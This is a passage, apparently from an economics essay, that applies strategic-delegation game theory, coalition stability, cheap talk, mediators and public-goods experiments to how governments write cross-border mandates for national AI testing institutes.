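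In *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, Polo and Tedeschi extend the result but make it less reassuring. They find that, with sufficiently flexible contracts, every outcome that both sides prefer to acting alone can be an equilibrium, including inefficient ones. Each principal (the owner or government that appoints an agent) takes the other agent's pattern of responses as given and chooses the point on it that it likes best. Flexible contracts let principals give those patterns almost any shape, so almost any outcome can be an equilibrium.

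Simple contracts allow far fewer outcomes. Polo and Tedeschi give the example of two firms selling the same product, whose owners pay managers by a fixed formula based on revenue and costs. There is a single equilibrium, in which each firm produces a fifth more than it would if the owners ran it themselves. The extra output lowers the price and reduces the owners' profits by 28%. Output decisions in such a market are substitutes, and the owners face the same problem as governments at g = −0.25. When the formula also includes the rival's profit in the right way, many other outcomes become possible. A plain cross-border weight resembles the formula without the rival's profit, and a reciprocal clause resembles the one that includes it.

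These results require the other side to see the contract. If government A changes its institute's weight in secret, institute B can't respond, so A has no selfish reason to choose a weight other than 0. Secrecy therefore returns both countries to w = 0. This leaves each of them 1.22 worse off at g = 0.25, but 0.07 better off at g = −0.25, because neither can gain from a visibly hostile mandate. Reciprocal clauses also fail, since an institute can't condition its behaviour on a contract it hasn't seen.

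The standard source for this objection is Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991). In Polo and Tedeschi's summary, Katz finds that most of the strategic effect of delegation disappears when contracts are secret. But Katz adds that terms that principals write into contracts for ordinary reasons, such as motivating an agent or sharing risk, can commit the agent even when outsiders can't read them. Similarly, if an institute promoted staff for finding serious faults anywhere, its researchers might keep looking for faults that mostly harm foreigners, whatever ministers privately preferred.

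Polo and Tedeschi show that the equilibria reached with public contracts, such as an institute's mandate, survive secret renegotiation if side deals waste some money and the waste grows with the size of the deal, even if the waste is very small. This result contradicts Katz's argument that secret renegotiation has the same effect as keeping the contract secret. The principals, here the governments, can write the main contract so that any move away from the agreed outcome would require a side deal that costs more than it brings in.

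Two other papers reach similar conclusions under different conditions. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) allow secret renegotiation between principals and agents who have private information. They find that public announcements can still commit the principals, depending on whether the agents' actions are complements and how the rival's actions affect each principal directly. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* deals with two competing firms whose contracts can change until they become common knowledge. The contracts still work as commitments, and the possible equilibria include the one with the highest joint profit. For institutes, this suggests that governments can renegotiate their mandates freely, provided that the final text is public before testing starts.

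### Governments that appoint less caring agents

The closest parallel to the institutes comes from climate policy, where governments also delegate decisions that affect other countries. *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler, 2017) models two governments that each choose an agent, such as an environment minister, to decide how many greenhouse gas emission permits the country will issue. Agents differ in θ, the weight they put on climate damage to their own country. An agent with θ = 1 shares the government's view, and one with a lower θ cares less about that damage. θ differs from w, the weight on damage and gains abroad, but governments manipulate both for the same reason.

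The governments first decide whether to link their permit markets, which would let firms buy permits abroad. They then choose agents, the agents issue permits, and firms trade them. If the markets stay separate, each agent's best decision doesn't depend on the other's, and both governments choose θ = 1, which is equivalent to g = 0.

Linking the countries' permit markets turns their decisions into substitutes, because when one country issues fewer permits, the price rises and the other issues more. Each government now wants an agent who cares less about damage than it does, to shift some of the emissions cuts onto its partner. Habla and Winkler illustrate this with numbers loosely based on China and the EU.

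| | China's gain | EU's gain | Global emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate markets | 4.42 | 2.70 | 3.81 |
| Linked markets, governments decide for themselves | 4.48 | 2.73 | 3.63 |
| Linked markets, governments choose agents | 4.49 | 2.67 | 3.75 |

China's government picks an agent with θ = −0.50, who treats climate damage as a benefit, while the EU picks one with θ = 0.96. Both sides would agree to link their markets if they did not delegate strategically. Given these agents, however, the EU does better with separate markets and refuses, so both lose a link that could have helped them.

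Mutual recognition of AI tests could have a similar effect. As long as each institute must run its own tests, a government can't rely on its partner to do the work. Once it can accept the partner's results, it has a reason to give its own institute a narrower mandate and wait for those results. If both governments do this, total testing falls, although the agreement was meant to avoid waste. The model suggests fixing the amount of testing each side owes before allowing either to rely on the other.

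The result doesn't require a linked market. An earlier version of the work, *Strategic Delegation and Non-cooperative International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler, 2015), assumes that each extra tonne of emissions does more damage than the last. Emissions decisions are then substitutes even with separate markets, meaning that if one country emits less, the other emits more. Both governments choose agents who care less about the damage than they do, and both would be better off if neither did.

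*The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets* (Arvaniti and Habla, 2021) models agents who negotiate a bargain that is efficient by their own standards. Governments still send delegates who care less about climate damage, because a delegate with little to gain from a deal can demand more. Emissions nevertheless end up lower than without cooperation, though one of the two governments may be worse off. On the paper's numbers, a jointly negotiated carbon market would not benefit both sides in any pairing of China, the EU and the United States, whereas a deal with emissions limits that firms can't trade would benefit both.

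The usual case for payments between governments is that they can make up for unequal gains, but the prospect of receiving one also encourages governments to appoint tougher delegates. The outcome also depends on who sets national policy if the talks fail. Arvaniti and Habla assume that the delegates do. If governments took that decision back, none could lose by negotiating, because each could always return to its own preferred policy.

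These models include calibrated examples but provide little evidence that governments really choose agents in this way. Habla and Winkler suggest that the 2014 appointment of Miguel Arias Cañete, whose family had been involved in the oil industry, as the EU's climate commissioner may have been a signal to other countries, but party politics could explain it equally well. Similarly, the US centre's instructions to resist some foreign regulation look like a negative weight, but a government might write them simply to please its own companies.

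### Control and cooperation

Governments usually worry about whether an institute does what they want. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates this problem from that of getting agents to work well together. The paper was written with AI systems in mind, acting on behalf of people, but its mathematics applies to any set of principals who each have one agent. It uses four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

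- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with those of its own principal. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best possible response, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how close the agents' preferences are to the total welfare of the group. It reaches 1 only when all the agents want the same thing.
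- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total the agents close by cooperating. If they make no individual mistakes, it has the same form as the share (C − N) / (E − N), except that it counts the agents' welfare instead of the governments'.

The paper proves that even with perfect control, the result can be almost as bad as possible. The example at g = 0 is a mild case of this. With w = 0, each institute shares its government's preferences exactly and makes no mistakes, so both measures of control equal 1. But the institutes' collective capability is 0, and the countries get 4 instead of 4.5.

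Setting both weights to 1 makes control worse, because neither institute then shares its own government's preferences. But the two institutes now have identical preferences, so collective alignment rises to 1 and both governments gain. A minister who judged the institute only by how closely it shared the government's preferences would therefore undo an arrangement that benefits the country.

Sourbut and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the principals' loss. The limit is the sum of the losses from agents not sharing their principals' preferences, agents' mistakes, failures to cooperate, and differences in how strongly the agents' preferences count. In simulations of random games, improving any one of the four measures tended to raise the principals' welfare, which supports working on several problems at once. However, they say they don't focus on how principals respond to each other's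 choice of agent. Researchers can therefore use the measures to diagnose a bad pair of mandates, but not to explain why the governments chose them.

### How well governments fit the assumptions

The models assume that each government knows the other's mandate. Britain, the United States and the EU publish their mandates, but none gives a number for the weight w. A foreign official can't tell from Britain's promise to share results whether w is 0.1 or 0.9. Habla and Winkler defend the assumption by arguing that senior political delegates usually have well-known agendas. That is more convincing for a minister than for a testing institute, whose staff and internal priorities outsiders hardly know.

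Governments can judge an institute by its record. If it regularly warns its partners and tests models in their languages, they can infer that it gives some weight to their interests, whatever its mandate says. But this takes years, and institutes must disclose enough for others to see a pattern. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, so even a friendly government will find it harder to judge how much weight the centre gives to foreign interests.

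Mandates also have to be hard to change, and the American one is set out only on a web page. Polo and Tedeschi's result suggests that a small obstacle to changing them may be enough. A law creates such an obstacle, as do published procedures, seconded staff and shared test equipment that a government would have to abandon. But the obstacle in their model applies to side deals between a principal and its own agent, and a new administration that openly rejects the old policy would not need one.

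A reciprocal clause limits the damage from such a reversal. At g = 0, a government that keeps w = 1 after its partner has dropped to w = 0 gets 3.5 until its institute notices the change, and 4 once the clause has lapsed. The partner gets 5 while the change stays hidden. If a breach is discovered only after an institute has failed to pass on an urgent warning, the clause may lapse too late to help.

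Repetition gives governments another reason to keep their word. Suppose the two governments play the g = 0 game every year, both starting from w = 1, and a breach ends cooperation for good. A government that breaks the agreement gets 5 once and then 4 every year, whereas one that keeps it gets 4.5 every year. Keeping the agreement is better for a government that values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. Most finance ministries discount the future far less steeply than that, but a government that expects to lose the next election might discount it that steeply. A race to release a powerful model before a rival could also make one year's advantage seem worth more than any later cooperation.

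The assumption that governments care only about themselves is too strong, and dropping it changes the outcome more than one might expect. Suppose that at g = 0 each government gives the other country's gains a weight of v. It then sets w equal to v, and the countries realise a share 2v − v² of the possible improvement. This share is 36% when v = 0.2 and 75% when v = 0.5. Even a small v helps this much because an institute that starts from the effort level best for its own country loses almost nothing at home by doing slightly more. Britain's early reference to "humanity" could therefore have been useful even if it didn't mean equal concern for everyone.

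The same reasoning applies when governments are rivals. A government that sees a competitor's gain as its own loss has a negative v, and at g = 0 it will write a negative weight into the mandate even though this gives it no strategic advantage. Better drafting can't fix this, because the mandate already reflects what the government wants.

Unlike a single player in these models, a government includes ministers, security agencies and legislators who may each want something different from the institute, and the institute's scientists may care about foreigners more than any of them do. A government that controls its institute imperfectly may therefore get a higher cross-border weight than it asked for. With more than two countries, a reciprocal clause would also have to specify how many partners could drop out before it lapsed. Real officials may also be more trusting, or more spiteful, than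 the models' players.

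## Models with many countries, private information or a shared agent

A government that leaves a two-country arrangement loses its only partner's extra testing. If it leaves a ten-member arrangement, the other nine may continue, so it could keep most of the benefit without doing extra testing itself. The Network has ten members, so the temptation to leave matters more there than in the two-country models.

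### Why large groups lose members

In an illustration with invented numbers, ten identical countries each run an institute. Every country gains 1 from each unit of testing effort, whichever institute makes it, and loses x²/2 when its own institute makes effort x. A country's net gain is therefore the total effort of all ten institutes minus half the square of its own institute's effort.

An institute that considers only its own country tests until the last unit costs 1, which happens at an effort of 1. If all ten do this, total effort is 10 and each country gains 9.5. If every institute instead weights all ten countries equally, each makes an effort of 10, total effort is 100 and each country gains 50.

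Suppose k countries form a group whose institutes give full weight to each other's gains and none to outsiders'. Each member makes effort k, and each outsider makes effort 1. One member considers leaving and expects the rest to stay.

1. Its own effort would fall from k to 1. This saves (k² − 1)/2, which is the same as (k − 1)(k + 1)/2.
2. Total effort would fall by k − 1, because the country does less itself.
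3. Each of the k − 1 remaining members would have one country fewer to serve and would cut its effort by 1, so total effort would fall by another k − 1.
4. Leaving pays if the saving is larger than the loss of 2(k − 1). That is true whenever k is greater than 3.

| Countries in the group | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Gain of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
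| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | none | 81.5 |

No group larger than three is stable, and a group of three is stable only if a country that is indifferent between staying and leaving stays. With three members, the ten countries gain 143 in total, compared with 95 without cooperation and 500 with full cooperation. That is about 12% of the possible improvement. The limit of three doesn't depend on the number of countries, so among 100 countries the share would be about 0.1%.

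Economists first showed this for pollution. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that treaties no third party can enforce improve little on the non-cooperative outcome when many countries share the resource. The test used above, under which a group is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, comes from the same literature.

The test assumes that the other countries keep cooperating when one leaves. If the other nine disbanded instead, the leaver would get 9.5 rather than 81.5, so all ten would stay. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, describe a separate literature that assumes this break-up and finds that full cooperation can survive under mild conditions. A reciprocal mandate that lapsed as soon as any country withdrew would create the same threat. But once one country had left, the remaining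 nine would each get 41.5 by continuing and 9.5 by disbanding, so they would have a strong incentive to rewrite the clause.

A country can stay in a group without doing what the group requires, and *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus 2004) treats compliance as a separate condition for a stable agreement. In the group of three, a member that formally stays in but secretly cuts its effort to 1 gets 13.5 instead of 11.5. A mandate can help with compliance, because an institute that really gives its partners full weight will make the effort even if nobody monitors it. But a mandate can't help with participation as long as the government itself decides whether to belong.

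### Repetition, payments and exclusion

Repeated dealings help in theory. As with two countries, the threat to end cooperation for good deters any government that values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's, because cheating brings 90.5 once and then 9.5 a year, instead of a steady 50. However, each of the nine innocent countries would lose 40.5 a year during the punishment, and all ten would gain by forgiving the offender. Barrett's 1994 paper includes a repeated model that allows only punishments the countries would not want to renegotiate, and agreements among many countries achieve little in that model too.

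Side payments can't keep ten identical countries together. Each would need at least the 81.5 it could get by leaving, or 815 in all, and the group produces only 500. Finus and McGinty show that side payments can be enough when countries differ. If one of the ten values each unit of testing 20 times as highly as the others do, full cooperation produces 4,205 in total, while the amounts that members could each get by leaving alone add up to 4,092.5. The country that values testing most could pay each of the others 383 to stay and still do better than if it left. At 18 times, side payments would not be enough. The United States might conceivably gain 20 times as much from testing as Kenya, but hardly 20 times as much as the European Union.

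Members can also keep some of the benefits of testing to themselves. The example assumes that everyone receives all the benefits, which is realistic for a repair inside a model but not for a warning. If outsiders received only 60% of the value of the members' testing, a country would get 49.1 by leaving the group of ten, so it would stay.

But if a member left anyway, the others would have to carry out the threat by withholding a warning that might protect a hospital, and their own citizens might object. Barrett (2008) raises a similar concern about trade restrictions in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. He argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy.

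### Broad and shallow or narrow and deep

An agreement could require less of its members in the hope of attracting more. Environmental treaties often fit this pattern. When Finus wrote, 186 parties had joined the framework convention on climate change, which set no specific limits, while only 38 industrialised countries had originally accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is a partial exception because it set specific limits and had 181 members. But cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals it restricted, and Finus reports evidence that the original targets were close to what countries would have done anyway.

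Spycher and Winkler (2022) analyse this trade-off in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, using an earlier model by Finus and Maus. Members of a "modest" agreement count only a fraction γ of the group's total gains when they choose their efforts. In the ten-country example, each member of a group of k countries makes effort γk. The largest stable group has (2 + √(3 − 2γ))/γ members, rounded down and capped at the number of countries.

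| Fraction γ | Largest stable group | Effort of each member | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 24% |
| 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | 48% |

The broad, shallow agreement works much better here. All ten countries join, each gains 28.9, and no member does less than it would have in the narrow group. On these figures, a network with many institutes and modest requirements would be a sensible choice.

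This result assumes that each country acts as one decision-maker. When Spycher and Winkler add agents, the result depends on who decides whether the country joins.

In their *weak delegation* game, governments decide whether to join, then appoint agents, who choose the efforts. Suppose k countries have joined and one government appoints a slightly more concerned agent. Under the agreement, every member's agent must take into account a fraction of what the new agent cares about, so all k countries do more. The government gets k units of extra effort and provides only one of them itself. Each government therefore keeps appointing more concerned agents until every member makes effort k, as it would under a fully ambitious agreement. At γ = 0.35, this requires agents about 2.9 times as concerned as their governments. A modest agreement is therefore no longer possible, and because governments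 foresee this when they decide whether to join, the group shrinks back to three.

In the *strong delegation* game, governments first appoint agents, who then decide on both membership and effort. The agents care 2.9 times as much as their governments, so they consider an effort of 10 modest and all join. Each country makes an effort of 10 and gains 50, which is the efficient outcome. Each government would rather leave and gain 81.5, but its agent makes that decision.

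This result could fail if one government appointed an agent who shares its own views while the other nine appointed concerned ones. That agent would stay out, the other nine would continue at effort 9, and the government would get its 81.5 after all. Spycher and Winkler take the group's size as given when they work out each government's choice of agent, so their analysis doesn't cover this case. In the ten-country example, at least, the governments would also have to agree on what kind of agent to appoint, and that agreement would need enforcing too.

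Spycher and Winkler also acknowledge that their general condition for full membership could require ten countries to appoint agents nine times as concerned as their governments, which they compare to a climate change denier choosing a radical activist. But in one of their calculations for ten countries, agents about five times as concerned produce the efficient outcome, and agents three times as concerned still produce 97% of the welfare. Another limit is that the weak version never has more than two members when countries' efforts are substitutes.

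The weak version fits the institutes better, since governments sign the agreements and then write or revise the mandates. It predicts that a few countries will cooperate closely and the rest will benefit from their work. But it assumes that members comply with the agreement. For emissions, Spycher and Winkler design a permit market that makes compliance in each member's interest. An international agency auctions some of the permits and shares the revenue equally. Nobody has designed an equivalent for AI testing, so even a modest agreement between institutes would depend on trust or on checks on compliance.

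### What a better-informed institute reports

In the models so far, every country has the same information. In practice, the home state's institute may have tested an AI model that no foreign institute has seen, so the foreign institutes must rely on what the home institute tells them.

Bank supervisors have a similar problem when a bank operates in two countries. *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, by Holthausen and Rønde, models supervisors who each serve their own country and exchange information through cheap talk, meaning messages that the receiver can't verify and that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. In the model, the supervisors can't achieve the best policy for closing a failing bank unless their countries' interests match perfectly, but the outcome improves as those interests get closer.

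A simple example with invented numbers shows why. A home state's institute learns a model's risk, r, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The host state then chooses a level of protection, such as restrictions on using the model in hospitals. The host's ideal level is r, but the home state prefers r − 0.1 because restrictions reduce its developer's sales. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and its ideal.

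If the host believed exact figures, an institute that found a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. The host would learn to add 0.1, the institute would report even lower figures, and the reports would soon be uninformative. A rough report can still be informative. The institute reports "lower risk" if r is below 0.7 and "higher risk" if it is above, and the host responds with protection of 0.35 or 0.85. At r = 0.7 the institute wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to move the dividing line.

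| Gap between the two ideals | Number of risk levels that reports can distinguish | Share of the host's loss from ignorance that reports remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% |

Rough reports are much better than none, but they result in too much protection for a model with a risk of 0.1 and too little for one with a risk of 0.65. Rønde and Holthausen's later version of *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* likewise finds that supervisors make both kinds of error when deciding whether to close a bank.

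A cross-border weight that counts the host's losses equally with the home country's reduces the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 and lets the institute's reports distinguish three levels. A duty to hand over complete results would help more. The home country's average loss is 0.041 when its institute can send only rough reports, and it would fall to 0.010 if the host knew the exact risk. Both countries would therefore gain from adopting such a duty before the test, but after the test an institute with an awkward result would want an exception.

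Cheap talk describes AI testing best when the host can't check the home institute's findings. This may happen when the institute sends only a short summary and keeps the details secret, as it might when testing a model's weapons-related capabilities. The description fits less well if the institute passes on full test records or its partner can rerun the tests on the same model, because the institute then has little room to distort its findings.

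Companies may also exploit the gap. Holthausen and Rønde find that a bank can spread its investments across countries so that it is less likely to be closed. A developer could perhaps do something similar by building data centres in the country whose institute tests its models, which would give that country more to lose from an alarming report.

According to the later version of the banking paper, the supervisors may do better if they hand the decision to a supranational supervisor, even one with no information of its own. One possible reason is that the home institute disagrees less with a neutral body than with the host, so it can send a more precise report. In the example, a body that weighed both countries equally would aim for r − 0.05, halfway between their ideals, which halves the disagreement. The host's average loss falls from 0.031 to 0.018, even though it has given up the decision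 to a body that doesn't fully share its interests. The home state's average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.018.

### One agent for several governments

A single agent acting for several governments could also solve the problem of effort, if they choose to use it. Game theorists model such an agent as a mediator, a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it. They often use the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, where player A's payoff is listed first.

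| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a mediator, both players defect and get 1. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) compares two extreme kinds of mediator. The weak kind doesn't react when a player opts out. If it offered to cooperate for both players, A could opt out and defect while the mediator still cooperated for B, and A would get 3 instead of 2. B could do the same, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

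A strong mediator can use the players who still delegate to punish anyone who withdraws. If A opts out, the mediator defects for B, and A gets at most 1. Both players therefore prefer to delegate, and cooperation is stable. This makes the efficient outcome possible but doesn't ensure it, because a player will accept anything that gives it at least the 1 it can guarantee itself. For example, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which player defects while the other cooperates, and each would still accept an average of 1.5.

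*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a gentler design. Each player submits the action it would take by itself and says whether it wants to delegate to the mediator. If both delegate, the mediator looks for the actions with the highest total payoff that leave neither player worse off than the submitted actions would. Two players who submit "defect" and delegate therefore cooperate and get 2 each. If only one delegates, the mediator changes nothing and both get 1.

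This mediator never tries to harm any player, yet it achieves what the weak mediator can't, because it cooperates for B only if A has also delegated. McAleer and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, delegating to it is never worse than taking the same action alone. For two institutes, the mediator would be a body that knew each one's planned testing and increased both programmes only if both governments had signed up.

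The guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players, and the design can fail badly, as in the ten-country example. If nine countries delegate, the Pareto mediator has each of them make effort 9, and the tenth gets 81.5 by staying out, so the earlier limit of three countries applies again. A punishing mediator could keep all ten in by ordering the other nine to stop testing if one withdrew. The country that withdrew would then get only 0.5, but the other nine would get 1 each instead of the 41.5 they could have had by carrying on without it. Few governments would leave their own public unprotected to punish another country.

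McAleer and colleagues also ran simulations in which computer programs learned by trial and error whether to delegate. In random games with two players and two actions, the punishing mediator could do as well as the Pareto one. It did worse with more players or actions, partly because it punishes whenever any player hasn't delegated. Programs that experiment at random are a poor model of governments, but a new arrangement among states would also start with some states outside it.

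All these mediators take the actions themselves. A shared agent for AI testing would therefore need control over staff, money and access to models, because governments could ignore a body that could only recommend more testing. The Pareto mediator also needs information about how much each player values the outcomes and what that player would have done alone, and a government could gain by understating what it planned to do alone. In McAleer and colleagues' table, a player who submits "cooperate" against one who submits "defect" gets 0 even if both delegate.

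Penalties can also change the result, and they can be smaller than expected. In an example from Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, two drivers choose whether to pay for parking, and an inspector who finds both parked illegally tickets only the first. If there are five illegal spaces, the fine must exceed five times the parking fee to make paying each driver's best choice whatever the other does. But a fine above twice the fee is enough to rule out every outcome except both paying, even if the drivers use a mediator that can punish, because any cheating then leaves at least one driver worse off than paying would have. This requires someone who can collect the fine, and nobody has that power over governments.

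Repeated dealings can replace a mediator's power to punish, since players can withdraw cooperation themselves in later rounds. But Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg note that this works less well when players observe each other's actions imperfectly, and that in some cases the possible outcomes shrink to roughly those achievable with a mediator that can't punish. Governments can see whether a partner has published a test report but may never find out that it withheld a warning, so repetition supports a duty to warn much less than a duty to publish.

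## Laboratory experiments in which groups act through representatives

In the models, a self-interested government gives outsiders no weight unless it gets something in return. Researchers have tested whether people behave like this by paying volunteers to play simple games through representatives. They usually use a public-goods game, in which players can put money into a shared pot that the experimenter increases and divides equally. The players face the same dilemma as the two households with the rats.

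In some experiments all the players share one delegate, much as citizens share a government. In others, several groups each send a delegate, and nobody has authority over all of them. National institutes are in the second situation, but the experiments with a shared delegate are a useful comparison because they show what a common authority can achieve.

### One delegate for everybody

In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) divided 216 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh, into 24 groups of nine. Each player had 100 tokens per period, worth 50 cents. Each token contributed paid 0.15 tokens to every member of the group. If all nine contributed everything, each got 135 tokens, but a player who contributed nothing while the other eight contributed everything got 220.

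All the groups began with five periods of individual decisions. In each period after that, 16 groups elected a delegate who set the contributions of all nine members, while the other eight groups continued to decide individually. Half the groups of each kind could also chat before deciding. By period 20, contributions in the groups without delegates had fallen to about 1% of the tokens where members could not chat and 13% where they could. In the groups with delegates, the average never fell below 85%.

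A delegate could have made the other eight members pay while contributing nothing, but delegates did this in only 6.9% of decisions. In 72.8%, they made everyone, including themselves, contribute in full. Voters had seen how much each candidate contributed in the early periods, and ten of the 16 groups first elected their highest contributor. They re-elected 93.3% of delegates who had made everyone contribute in full, but only 30% of those who had exploited the whole group. Elections protected minorities less well. In one group, a delegate and four allies made the remaining four members pay for everybody and kept winning five votes to four.

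These voters didn't need to be generous. A selfish voter also prefers 135 tokens to 100, and there were no outsiders to consider.

In a second experiment with 12 more groups, each member first chose whether to accept the delegate's authority, much as governments choose whether to join an agreement. Groups that could chat contributed 60% of their tokens, compared with 11.4% for groups that couldn't. The successful groups agreed that the delegate would contribute everyone's tokens if all nine joined and nothing if anyone stayed out.

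This is the threat to disband that would hold ten countries together in the earlier example. In the laboratory, if one member left, the other eight would each get 120 tokens by continuing and 100 by stopping, so punishing the leaver would cost each of them 10 cents. Even at this low cost, only three of the six groups that could chat kept up full contributions in most periods.

### Delegates who face other delegates

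*Providing global public goods* (Kocher, Tan and Yu, 2014) reports an experiment that parallels the institutes more closely. It divided 126 students in Munich into 14 societies of nine, each made up of three groups of three. Everyone received 20 points per period for 18 periods, and each point contributed gave each of the society's nine members one sixth of a point. In six societies, people chose their own contributions. In the other eight, each group elected a delegate every three periods to set the contributions of all three members.

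For each point a group contributes, its own members get back half a point and the other two groups receive one point between them. A delegate who gives outsiders a weight of w should therefore contribute only if 0.5 + w is at least 1. This means w must be at least one half, the same threshold as for the caretakers with the rats.

| What the delegate wants | What she does | Share of points contributed |
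|---|---|---|
| Most money for herself | Makes the other two pay and pays nothing | 66.7% |
| Most money for her group | Contributes nothing for anyone | 0% |
| Most money for all nine people | Contributes everything for everyone | 100% |
| What delegates did on average | Usually set equal contributions | 48.3% |

Kocher and colleagues describe the result as disappointing because they compare it with the 66.7% that selfish delegates would produce. For the institutes, the better comparison is with the 0% that loyal agents of self-interested groups would contribute, because an official who tests AI models can't enrich herself by making her compatriots pay for more tests. The delegates contributed almost half, and since gains rise in proportion to contributions, the countries in the experiment realised 48% of the possible joint gain.

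People who decided for themselves contributed only 9.6%. This comparison overstates the benefit of delegation, because electing a delegate also reduced three decision-makers to one. Tavoni and Winkler (2021), in *Domestic Pressure and International Climate Cooperation*, attribute the whole improvement to reduced free-riding within each group and point out that the incentive to free-ride on other groups remained. A country already has a government that can decide for it, so measuring what an institute adds would require comparing groups that decide as a unit with groups that send a delegate, which Kocher and colleagues did not do.

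At the first election, 19 of the 24 groups chose the member who had contributed most in earlier rounds. Those rounds took place inside the group of three, so voters may have wanted someone who wouldn't exploit them, rather than a delegate who would be generous to outsiders. The members they chose were also fairly generous to outsiders.

Their later choices favored outsiders less. The more a group had contributed above its society's average, the less likely it was to re-elect its delegate. Average contributions fell from about 60% at the start to around 35% at the end. Over the whole period, one society averaged 76.5%, while the three lowest averaged between 25% and 36%.

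Elections made delegates treat their own members well. Delegates set equal contributions in 85.4% of decisions. Even those who had exploited both partners in an earlier one-off task without an election set equal contributions in 164 of 189 decisions while they could still be re-elected. Outsiders had no vote, so wanting re-election also gave delegates a reason to contribute less to the common pot.

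Kocher and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bernard and others in which groups shared a limited resource. The groups avoided overusing the resource when the median of the delegates' proposals bound every group. When each group voted on its own level of use, use was higher and rose over time. The European Union's common office resembles the binding arrangement, and the Network resembles the one in which each group set its own use.

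### Games with a target

Climate experiments often use a collective-risk game, in which players who miss a joint target will probably lose whatever money they kept. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports one with 630 people. Each had €40 per game and played three games of ten rounds. A group reached its target if its members contributed half their money on average. If it fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing the rest.

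Each of the three treatments had 15 groups. The groups were made up of six individuals, 18 individuals, or six "countries" of three people, with each country acting through a representative. In the first game, 60% of the groups of six individuals reached the target, compared with 33% in each of the other two treatments. With so few groups, the gap in success rates could be due to chance, but the representatives also contributed significantly less than the players in the groups of six individuals.

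The experimenters had picked these first representatives at random, so voters' choices can't explain the difference. Acting for two other people who were watching seems to have been enough to make them less cooperative. *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2015) reviews several earlier experiments with the same pattern and one exception, a game in which both sides wanted to coordinate but preferred different ways of doing so.

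After the first game, the representatives whom voters kept had contributed less than those they removed. After the second, this difference was no longer significant. This partly fits a prediction that Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011) describe in their survey *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, that voters elect politicians who care less about a shared problem than the voters do.

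However, most of Milinski and colleagues' voters chose somebody like themselves. Before each election, everyone pledged how they would act as representative. Players with selfish pledges voted for selfish candidates 71.3% of the time, and players with fair pledges voted for fair ones 78.9% of the time. This is little evidence that people deliberately chose delegates tougher than themselves, but it doesn't rule that out, because someone who is generous in private might still pledge to be tough on the group's behalf. Representatives mostly kept their pledges, and those with selfish pledges contributed less than those with fair ones.

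Selfish representatives did well because others made up for their low contributions. If nobody contributes, a player can expect to keep only €4 of the €40, so someone who can close the gap alone gains by contributing anything up to €36. Fair representatives covered the selfish ones' shortfall in four of the 15 groups in the first game and in ten in the third. Near a target, contributions are substitutes, and the models predict that governments appoint less caring agents in this case.

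Milinski and colleagues call this behaviour extortion. In a later experiment, *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down. A government that neglects AI testing could therefore expect others to make up for the missing tests only if their own safety depended on it. If each test brings a small separate benefit, the other governments would probably cut back on testing too.

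İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) divided societies of twelve people into four teams of three. Each team elected a delegate once, for the whole experiment, so delegates faced no pressure to win re-election. If the delegates' total contribution reached a threshold, every team kept the money it had not contributed. Otherwise, each team risked losing part of it. Each delegate split the team's earnings equally with the other two members and so had no financial reason to disagree with them.

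In one treatment, each of the delegate's two teammates could send her a suggested contribution, which she was free to ignore. Delegates in this treatment contributed significantly less than people who played for themselves, because they gave more weight to the lower suggestion. The 2015 version of the paper reports only a small reduction when teammates could not send messages. If a science ministry favours sharing results and a security agency opposes it, an institute that hears from both might likewise give more weight to the agency, though nobody has tested this.

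### Why delegates gave outsiders anything

Kocher and colleagues' game is the cleanest test of the prediction that self-interested principals choose w = 0. Its payoffs are linear, so one group's contribution doesn't change the value of another's, and Tavoni and Winkler note that this removes the usual strategic motive for choosing a delegate unlike oneself. Voters also saw no record of the other groups' candidates before the first election, so they could hardly have chosen a generous delegate in response to another group's choice. The models would predict zero contributions in this game.

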